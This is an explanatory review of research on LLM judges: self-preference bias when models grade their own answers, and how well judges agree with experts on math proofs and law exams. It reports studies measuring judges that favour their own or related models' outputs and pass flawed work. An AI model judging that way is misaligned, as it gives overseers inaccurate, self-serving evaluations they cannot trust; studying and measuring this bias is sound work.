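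Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a substitution. Suppose Qwen answers 12 to a problem whose answer is 15, and GPT-4o answers 15. The judge, Qwen, first compares its own solution with GPT-4o's. The researchers then replace Qwen's solution with another model's wrong solution to the same problem and have Qwen compare that with GPT-4o's. The problem is just as hard, but neither solution is now Qwen's own. The difference measures how much authorship matters:

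*excess self-preference = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer*

They took the probabilities from the judge's output and averaged them over both orders of presentation. Where several models had failed on the same problem, they also averaged over all the substitutes.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier lines of research this way, including the experiments by Chen and colleagues. In each cell below, the first figure is the probability that the judge chooses its own wrong answer. The second is the probability that it chooses another model's wrong answer, calculated by subtracting the reported excess from the first figure.

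| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% / 37.6% | 35.5% / 35.2% | 29.6% / 28.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% / 41.3% | 43.2% / 42.3% | 41.0% / 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% / 25.2% | 65.4% / 42.1% | 38.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.1% / 36.7% | 67.6% / 50.5% | 15.3% / 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% / 34.1% | 62.0% / 42.7% | 25.8% / 15.5% |

On MATH500, seven of the 11 judges were no more likely to choose their own wrong answer than another model's. Only Qwen2.5 32B and 72B had a statistically significant excess, and the 72B result rests on just 20 wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues report a starting figure of 54.1% for the 72B model, compared with 86.2% in Chen and colleagues, probably because Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities while Chen and colleagues count final verdicts. On MBPP+, seven judges had a statistically significant excess, but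 none exceeded about 10 points.

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that, on average across the earlier findings they tested, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control. This average understates the remaining bias in the judges that have it, because a judge that prefers other models' wrong answers counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets the judges that prefer their own. For Qwen2.5 72B, 37% of the measured self-preference remained on MATH500, 31% on MMLU and 40% on MBPP+.

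The substitute answer might also be more obviously wrong than the judge's own, so Roytburg and colleagues ran a stricter version using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer. If a judge wrongly computes the answer as 12, that error no longer favours its own solution, because both solutions end in 12. Averaged over the three benchmarks, only three of the 11 judges still favoured their own solutions: Llama 3.3 70B by 13 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 12 and Qwen2.5 72B by 8. These three seem to favour something about their own solutions besides the final answer, such as the style or line of argument.

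If difficulty causes most of judges' preference for their own answers, a judge that can see the correct answer should show little of it. Chernyshev and colleagues' results on U-MATH fit this. Their judge had the correct final answer, and they found no sign that models favour their own solutions.

Roytburg and colleagues are less optimistic about reasoning than Chen and colleagues are. They tested short reasoning with five judges and describe the evidence that it reduces the excess as inconsistent. On MATH500, the excess rose for three of the five judges, including Qwen2.5 14B, where it went from −2.8 to 18.4 points. In their figures, it fell for all five judges on MMLU and for four on MBPP+, although their text describes a rise on MMLU. This comparison is rough because the numbers of wrong answers differ greatly between the runs with and without reasoning.

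### Measuring self-preference without known answers

For legal writing and other open-ended answers, researchers need a substitute for the known answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use the majority verdict of three outside judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3:

*DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the outside judges give them*

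For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's, while the outside judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself by their standard. Llama as the judge gave them 50.0%, and comparing only the two models' ratings would suggest that Qwen favoured itself. The outside judges are an imperfect standard, since they agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

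On this measure, larger models have less self-preference, the opposite of what Chen, Wei and colleagues found. When each model judged its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, Qwen2.5 0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B had a score of 2.1. One reason is that the DBG score covers every pair, while harmful self-preference covers only pairs in which the judge's answer is worse. A large model has few such pairs, so they barely affect its DBG score.

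Guessing also raises the DBG score of a weak model. A judge that can't tell two answers apart and picks at random chooses its own 50% of the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points even though it has no preference for itself. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues suggests that guessing raised the score of Qwen2.5 0.5B in this way. Among answers that the outside judges had ranked below Llama's, it chose its own with a probability of 49.8% and another model's with a probability of 50.0%. For Qwen2.5 14B, which looked almost unbiased on the DBG score, the probability was 9.2 points higher for its own answers than for another model's.

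Style accounts for some of the bias. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same attractive style, the DBG score of base Llama 3.1 8B (the version without chat training) fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. *Beyond the Surface* tests instruction following, translation and truthfulness, so this result may not hold for mathematics or code.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compare answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 tasks on five criteria, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of ten. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs in both orders. A model's self-preference is the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs that didn't include its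 own answers.

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a self-preference of −0.229. Models that wrote better answers were not reliably fairer judges.

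Yang and colleagues' baseline probably does not remove a judge's general taste in style, as they say it does. It includes every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever style the judge likes. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges like, it could score highly for self-preference without treating its own answers specially. The study also offers little evidence on code, which makes up only three of the 100 tasks.

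Judging by separate criteria reduced self-preference in the four models that Yang and colleagues tried it on. Each model chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of that came from LongCat, where it fell by 69.9%.

### Judging code one program at a time

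Pairwise judging puts a judge's own answer in direct competition with another, so pointwise judging might leave less room for self-preference. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models write Java and Python functions and then judge each other's functions, their own and human-written ones as correct or incorrect. They compared the verdicts with unit tests:

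*bias = share of functions the judge passes − share that pass the tests*

Only GPT-4-turbo was significantly more generous to its own code. On Java, it overrated its own functions by 0.41 and other models' functions by 0.19 to 0.35, a difference that Crupi and colleagues class as negligible. The 0.35 was for GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI. This might mean that GPT-4-turbo favours models from its own family, but it could equally mean that the GPT models' bugs are harder to spot than those of the smaller open models. GPT-4-turbo was an unreliable judge in any case, as it passed half of all incorrect Java functions.

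Crupi and colleagues also report that all eight judges underrated human-written code, by between 0.22 and 0.72 on Java. Any imperfect judge would get this result, because the researchers kept only problems whose human-written solution passed the tests, so every mistake on that code counted as underrating. GPT-4-turbo's figure of −0.47 means that it rejected 47% of correct human-written functions. It rejected only 28% of all correct Java functions, so it may have been harsher on human code, but the models' correct functions probably also came from easier problems.

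### Do yes-or-no criteria remove the effect?

A unit test leaves no room for taste. If a judge only has to predict whether a program passes a given test, any favoritism should be hard to justify. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this by turning 5,685 unit tests for 177 LiveCodeBench problems into yes-or-no criteria. They measured how often each of 12 judges wrongly marked a failed test as passed, for its own programs and for those of models from other families:

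*self-preference ratio = false acceptance rate on its own outputs ÷ average false acceptance rate on unrelated models' outputs*

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Some of the most accurate judges had the highest ratios:

| Judge | Accuracy | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 5.97 |
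| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 |

GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 and still catch most of its own failures. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failed tests and 10% of its own would have that ratio and could still be 97% accurate overall. Difficulty may explain some of the ratio too. When a weak model's program fails a test, the bug may be obvious, whereas GPT-5's program probably fails because GPT-5 overlooked a case, which it is likely to overlook again as a judge. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but the ratio of 20 is not adjusted for either.

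The form of judging affected self-preference on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. Judges favoured their own answers much more when they compared two answers than when they checked criteria or gave one overall score. Checking criteria didn't clearly reduce self-preference compared with giving an overall score, and judges that saw one criterion at a time showed slightly more of it than those that saw the whole list. Giving GPT-5 and the Claude models more reasoning effort didn't reduce it. These effects were small for most judges. Eleven of the 12 had self-preference ratios above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

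A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference on IFEval but didn't eliminate it, and it didn't lower accuracy. Pombal and colleagues found that including accurate judges helped more than including judges from different families.

Judges can also favour other models from their own family, such as a larger or smaller Gemma model. Pombal and colleagues calculated the same ratio for these related models and found similar results. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own or a related model's. Excluding a model from judging its own answers is therefore not enough if a related model replaces it. This is also a reason to use panels of judges from different families in law, where no unit test can reveal the favouritism.

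## How closely do judges agree with mathematicians who grade proofs?

The best judges agree with an expert on whether an olympiad proof passes or fails about as often as two experts agree with each other. These judges are much more lenient than experts on university mathematics, where even the one that matched experts best passed 38% of flawed proofs. Assigning partial credit is harder for them than giving a pass-or-fail verdict. The same judge can also be too generous on one set of proofs and too harsh on another.

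### Why a proof is harder to grade than an answer

Take the statement that if *a*² divides *b*², where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers, then *a* divides *b*. Here is an invented proof:

> Since *a*² divides *b*², there is a whole number *k* with *b*² = *ka*². Taking square roots gives *b* = √*k* × *a*. Since *a* and *b* are whole numbers, √*k* is a whole number too. So *a* divides *b*.

The statement is true and each line looks routine, but the third sentence doesn't follow from the second. We know only that √*k* equals *b* ÷ *a*, and a ratio of two whole numbers need not be whole (3/2, for example). The proof also needs the fact that the square root of a whole number is either whole or irrational.

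Graders can reasonably disagree about how many points to take off for this gap. One might take off a single point because the missing fact is well known, while another might give the proof very few points because they consider that fact the only hard part of the problem. Graders also have to recognize a correct proof that differs from the official solution, such as one that compares the prime factors of *a* and *b*.

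Even specialists often disagree about partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. *RefGrader*, a 2025 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader, found that the model reliably flagged incorrect solutions but had trouble assigning them partial credit.

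### Seven judges on university mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with experts on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses in ten fields, including complex analysis and graph theory. Five models (GPT-5 Pro, o3-deep-research, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2) wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them, each in their own field. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements.

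The experts scored each proof 1, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. A complete proof gets 1, a proof with one small oversight gets 0.9, and a proof with one isolated error gets 0.75. A proof needs at least 0.9 to pass, so the verdict can depend on whether the grader counts a flaw as an oversight or an error. The square-root proof above would pass if the grader decided it had failed to explain a known fact, but fail if the grader decided it had drawn a false inference.

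Each problem had two rubrics. The expert rubric accepted standard theorems and steps that a specialist would find trivial, while the course-specific rubric penalized a proof for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both rubrics, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them to match their own standards. The experts then graded with the expert rubric only. Seven judges, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, graded with each rubric in turn.

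The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. With the same rubric, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge closest to the experts overall, passed 74.1%, including 38.0% of those the experts had failed. The judges' average scores were also too high. The experts' average was 0.795, compared with 0.830 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.855 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 0.878 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.901 for Llama 4 Maverick.

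DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because its wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancelled out. It accepted 39.6% of flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of sound ones. In 1,000 proofs with the same mix of sound and flawed proofs, it would wrongly pass about 128 and wrongly fail about 83. About 211 verdicts would be wrong, but the number of passes would be only about 45 too high.

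The error rates for all seven judges with the course-specific rubric show the same pattern:

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 67% |
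| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 62% |

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges largely ignore the rubric, because GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 with the expert rubric to 0.67 with the course-specific one. But the experts never graded with the course-specific rubric, so a judge that followed it perfectly might show a similarly small drop. DeepSeek-V3 did respond to the stricter rubric. Its false rejection rate rose from 12.3% to 16.1%, and its false acceptance rate fell by 4.5 points.

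GPT-5.2 Pro may also have had an advantage because it graded with rubrics it had drafted. The researchers point out that experts revised the drafts and that judges showed almost no preference for proofs by models from their own family. The second point doesn't rule out this advantage, since a judge could apply its own rubric unusually well without favoring any model's proofs.

### What the lenient judges let through

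Some of the leniency came from judges accepting the problem statement as correct. One algebra problem mistakenly asked for a proof of a false statement, and some solvers "proved" it by inventing algebraic properties. The experts noticed and gave such a proof 0, while nearly every judge gave it 0.9. In another problem, half of the statement was false, and a solver correctly gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 confirmed the counterexample was valid but took off a quarter of the marks because the solver hadn't proved the statement as asked.

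GPT-5.2 Pro also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to several submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error message because the solver had failed to produce a proof. These scores don't affect the pass rate, but they raise the average.

The judges had to give a score before explaining it, which might account for some of their leniency. However, they were still lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a plain pass or fail. In runs that allowed a written analysis, judges often described a serious flaw and still gave a passing or overly generous score.

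Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16). The researchers take this as a sign that these judges favor proofs that look rigorous. The correlation may instead arise because better proofs contain more notation, though GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed no such link.

### How one judge can be both lenient and harsh

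In the study, DeepSeek-V3 inflated scores by up to 0.20 in one field of mathematics and scored 0.14 too low in another. The low scoring was in complex analysis with the expert rubric. The largest inflation was probably in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max had their largest inflation (0.36 and 0.30).

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous, and that in complex analysis they penalize proofs for leaving out steps that experts take for granted. The share of sound proofs in each field probably matters too, because a judge can be too lenient only on flawed proofs and too harsh only on sound ones. The solvers did very well in complex analysis, whereas in combinatorics the pass rate was 27.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.1% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

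Suppose DeepSeek-V3 has the same error rates everywhere, accepting 39.6% of flawed proofs and rejecting 12.3% of sound ones. In a field where 95% of proofs are sound, it will pass

*0.95 × 87.7% + 0.05 × 39.6% ≈ 85%*

which is ten points too few. In a field where 40% are sound, it will pass about 59%, which is 19 points too many. Subtracting its average inflation from every result would make the first figure worse. The real differences between fields may have other causes as well, and the complex analysis figure rests on few problems.

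### Thirteen graders and 5,062 olympiad proofs

Judges look much better in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. Thirteen people graded the proofs over four weeks. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They marked proofs as correct or incorrect, following guidelines on which omissions were acceptable, but could abstain or record that they were unsure.

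After the first several hundred proofs, the grading page also showed graders a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, without a verdict. This could have biased the human labels towards o4-mini's judgments, but the graders agreed with its verdicts about as often before the change as after it.

Two people graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each grader independently makes a mistake with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

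*0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²*

This gives *p* ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, which clearer guidelines could not have prevented.

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested judges on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label with a single run and with a majority vote over five runs.

| Judge | One run | Majority of five |
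|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

The researchers call the best of these judges human-level, which is fair for this task. If 5% of the labels are wrong and GPT-5's mistakes are independent of the graders', GPT-5 misjudged about 6% of the proofs on a single run. The weaker judges are worse than they look in the table, because a judge that failed every proof would score 64%, more than GPT-4.1 did. The accuracy figures also don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

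GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates imply that it agreed with the experts on only about 82% of the university proofs, although it is newer than GPT-5. The olympiad and university tests differ in too many ways to isolate the reason for the lower agreement. The olympiad judges gave only a pass or fail, using a prompt that the researchers had carefully refined, and the university proofs may contain subtler gaps.

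Some of the same researchers remained cautious about judges. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of proof style that uses only problems with known final answers, partly to avoid the known biases of judges that assess full proofs. A judge still checks that each proof is complete, but checking the final answer first filters out many wrong proofs.

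### Choosing the best of eight proofs

A judge can also help find the best of several proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then judge them. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini graded each proof separately, either as correct or incorrect or on a scale from 0 to 7, one of the top-rated proofs was correct 36% of the time. When it compared the proofs in pairs, the highest-ranked one was correct 47% of the time.

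Marking proofs separately stopped helping after about five candidates, probably because of ties, as when judges scored programs separately. Pairwise rankings continued to improve with more candidates. The best ranking method compared each proof with several others, but it did only about three points better than a simple knockout tournament, which needs far fewer comparisons.

More than half of the proofs selected by pairwise ranking were still wrong, so the method can help get better proofs from a model but can't be used to certify that they are correct.

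### Has leniency shrunk?

An early study, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), evaluated models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that judges graded the solutions poorly. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to that study's small number of problems, its older judges and the harder task of giving a mark instead of a pass or fail.

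Ospanov and colleagues returned to the same six problems in 2026 with 20 judges, old and new, which makes it possible to compare generations on the same material. They took official solutions and planted errors in them, each meant to cost a certain number of points. The judges saw the original solution and the marking scheme. These are the average differences between a judge's marks and the experts', on a scale from 0 to 7:

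| Judge | Average difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.1 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.1 to +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.2 to +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | −0.6 |

The ranges cover two settings of the same model. Leniency fell by about two thirds between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but Gemini didn't improve from one version to the next. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average leniency was near zero, but its marks still differed from the experts' by about 1.5 points on average. The two human annotators scored 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. No judge reached 0.70 with ordinary prompting, even with a majority vote over 16 runs.

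Some judges went from too generous to too harsh when they weren't given the official solution and marking scheme. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks were 0.4 to 0.6 points too low on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning switched off went from 2.1 points too high to 2.5 too low. A marking scheme awards points for each completed part of a proof, so a judge without one may give little credit once it finds an error.

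Comparing false acceptance rates across studies is a poor way to measure progress. In tests by Naik and colleagues, GPT-5.2 accepted about 5% of flawed olympiad proofs, while GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of flawed university proofs. That difference is larger than most differences between successive model generations.

### Why one correction does not fit all

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports newer results on a sample of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. The judges were given a reference solution and could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, with 6 or more counting as a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the experts' pass-or-fail decision on 85.5% of the proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. The reported scores imply that Claude accepted about 17% of the failing proofs and rejected 7% of the passing ones.

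Three cheaper open models judged all 1,000 proofs, and then another 435 from ProofBench with the same prompt. These error rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall:

| Judge | IMO-GradingBench: false acceptance | False rejection | ProofBench: false acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% | 5% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
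| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% | 8% | 15% |

Of the three judges, DeepSeek had the highest kappa on IMO-GradingBench and the lowest on ProofBench, and the reverse was true of Gemma. On IMO-GradingBench, Gemma passed 508 proofs, about 1.5 times as many as the 341 the experts passed. Dividing Gemma's 108 passes on ProofBench by that ratio gives an estimate of 72 sound proofs, but the experts passed 94. DeepSeek's count seemed to need no correction on IMO-GradingBench, where it passed 340 proofs, but it passed only 73 on ProofBench.

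Some of these errors are disputes about partial credit. All three judges passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed, and 32 of those had expert marks of 4 or 5. The judges couldn't give either mark, so they had to choose between 1, which fails, and 6, which passes. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of the proofs on which the judges unanimously disagreed with the experts, without showing it either side's verdict. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its verdict often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

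Stricter grading can also just replace one kind of error with the other, as some strict prompts did on olympiad proofs. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut false acceptance of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but false rejection rose and overall agreement with human graders didn't improve.

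## How do judges perform on legal analysis?

When given a reference answer, the best LLM judges agree with legal experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. This evidence is thin because experts checked only 45 or 50 answers in each of the main studies. A judge's average mark can also be almost exactly right even when its marks for individual answers are far off. There is little direct evidence on how answer order, answer length and self-preference affect legal verdicts, so conclusions about them rest mostly on evidence from other fields.

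### Why experts disagree about legal answers

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) includes a question from a law exam at the University of Zurich. Two people living in Switzerland and one living in France sign a contract that sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. One of the Swiss residents wants to start arbitration against the other. Students had to decide whether the Swiss statute on international disputes determines the validity of the arbitration clause.

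The relevant chapter applies only if the arbitration has its seat in Switzerland and at least one party lives abroad. Switzerland's highest court counts only the parties to the proceedings, so the professor concludes that the chapter does not apply, but notes that the court's view is disputed. A student who counted everyone who signed the contract would include the French resident and could defend the opposite conclusion.

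A language model answered yes to a legal exam question, but it relied on the wrong article and did not address where the parties lived. An LLM judge gave the answer 0.2 out of 1. A low mark is fair regardless of which conclusion is better, because most of the marks in such an exam are for finding the right rule, setting out its conditions and applying each one to the facts.

Graders often disagree about how many points to deduct for each missing step. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on Germany's scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points, and only 42% of marks were within one point of the answer's average. Four points is a pass, so the choice of grader can determine whether a student fails or passes comfortably.

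### Can a judge replace a human grader?

When experts disagree this much, no single mark can serve as the ground truth. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing whether the judge could replace one of the human graders. The test leaves out one grader at a time and checks whether that grader or the judge comes closer to the remaining graders' marks.

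Suppose three graders give an answer 4, 7 and 8, and the judge gives it 7. The comparison leaves out each grader in turn and checks whether the judge or that grader is closer to the other two marks. The judge beats the first grader, because 7 is much closer than 4 to the remaining marks of 7 and 8. It also beats the third grader, because 7 is closer than 8 to the remaining marks of 4 and 7. It ties with the second grader, who also gave a 7, and a tie counts for both sides.

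Repeating this for every answer gives two figures for each grader:

*judge's share = answers on which the judge is at least as close as the grader ÷ all answers compared*

*grader's share = answers on which the grader is at least as close as the judge ÷ all answers compared*

The judge beats a grader if its share is significantly higher than the grader's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that human graders cost more. With ε = 0.15, a judge can come out slightly behind a grader and still be worth using. After a correction for testing several graders at once, the result is

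*winning rate = graders the judge beats ÷ all graders*

A judge passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5. With five graders, a rate of 0.60 means that the judge beat three of them, not that 60% of its marks were right. A rate of 0.00 doesn't mean that every grader was better. The judge may have been closer on most answers, but there were too few answers to rule out luck. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three graders and 50 to 100 answers.

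The test can't detect mistakes that the graders share. If most of them misread a statute, a judge that misreads it the same way will look good. The standard version is meant for studies in which the same people grade every answer. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a version that doesn't require this. LLMs passed it in about half of the real-data set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

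### Swiss law exams

The Zurich exams contain 2,841 open questions with professors' reference answers. To find a suitable judge, Fan and colleagues had three experts mark the same 50 LLM-written answers from 0 to 10. Correlations between pairs of experts' marks ranged from 0.66 to 0.75, and the marks differed by 1.95 points on average.

The judges use holistic judging with a reference solution. They compare the answer with the professor's, briefly explain the differences and give one overall score. The table shows their results with no allowance (ε = 0). The last column averages each judge's share over the three experts.

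| Judge | Winning rate | Average judge's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.780 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.760 |
| Lowest score from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.713 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.660 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.00 | 0.573 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.527 |
| A score of 3 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.507 |

Four single judges passed, and two of them beat all three experts. Qwen3-32B did barely better than giving every answer a 3 would.

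For their benchmark, Fan and colleagues use the lowest of the three scores from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. This probably works because some judges are too generous. GPT-4o's marks were 1.19 points above the experts' average, and taking the lowest score removes much of that excess. The three judges together also cost less than the strongest commercial judges.

The judges came from different families mainly so that no model could raise its own score or a relative's. Such favoritism is plausible, but the paper's evidence for it is weak. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers an average of 56.7 out of 100, about 11.5 points more than the other two judges gave them. But it was also generous to other models, giving GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, about 14.4 points more than the other two did. A fair test of self-preference has to subtract this general leniency.

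The results may somewhat overstate how well the judges perform. Fan and colleagues used the same 50 answers to compare several combinations and to show that the chosen one works. The experts, who were co-authors, had also seen the judge's instructions, which may have brought their marks closer to the judge's.

### German case solutions

Nagl and colleagues tested judges on written solutions to German legal cases. Their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also receives a model solution but uses decomposed judging, with ten separate scores worth 100 points in total. Reaching the correct result earns at most 20 points. The judge must credit other defensible solutions and shouldn't deduct points twice when an early mistake affects later steps.

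To check the judge, five human reviewers marked 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution from a person working without AI, one from a person using AI and one from a model. Three of the reviewers marked each solution, without knowing who or what had written it.

On the 30 human-written solutions, including those written with AI help, the judge's average mark was 0.01 points below the reviewers'. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over 30 solutions, so this difference isn't directly comparable to the reviewers' disagreement on individual solutions, where the highest and lowest marks were 23.9 points apart on average.

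An invented example shows how much an average can hide. The pass mark is 50, as in the German study:

| Solution | Reviewers' average | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | −15 |
| 3 | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| 4 | 70 | 55 | −15 |

The judge's average mark is exactly right, but every individual mark is 15 points off. The judge also passes solution 1, which should fail, and fails solution 2, which should pass.

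In the German study, the judge's marks for human-written solutions were off by 10.8 points on average, or 2.7 points on the 18-point scale. The differences from the reviewers' average had a standard deviation of 13.4 points.

That is a lot for one student's exam, but another human reviewer might do no better. If reviewers' marks vary independently and follow a bell curve, an average gap of 23.9 points among three reviewers implies a standard deviation of about 14. The difference between a fourth reviewer's mark and the average of the first three would then have a standard deviation of

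*√(14² + 14² ÷ 3) ≈ 16 points*

By this rough estimate, the judge is about as reliable as one more reviewer, although neither is reliable enough for a close pass-or-fail decision.

### Human-written and model-written solutions

Nagl and colleagues ran the alternative annotator test on six judges, with ε = 0.15. The table shows how far each judge's average score was from the reviewers' average, in points out of 100, and the judge's winning rate.

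| Judge | Human-written: difference | Winning rate | Model-written: difference | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | 0.60 | +1.4 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | 0.40 | +6.9 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | 0.40 | +18.2 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | 0.20 | +5.8 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | 0.00 | +16.7 | 0.00 |

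A judge's average mark is a poor guide to whether it can replace a reviewer. GPT-5.4-mini's average was almost exactly right for both kinds of solution, but it passed the test on one kind and beat no reviewer on the other. Sonnet and Gemini had the same winning rate on human-written solutions, even though Gemini's marks were about six points higher.

The winning rates are very uncertain because each reviewer marked only 14 to 21 of the human-written solutions and 7 to 11 of the model-written ones, far fewer than Calderon and colleagues recommend. On the model-written solutions, Opus was closer than one reviewer on eight of nine, which counted as a win, but closer than another on only seven of nine, which didn't. For GPT-5.4-mini's rate of 0.60, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Leaving out two solutions that Opus had failed to score raised that rate to 0.80.

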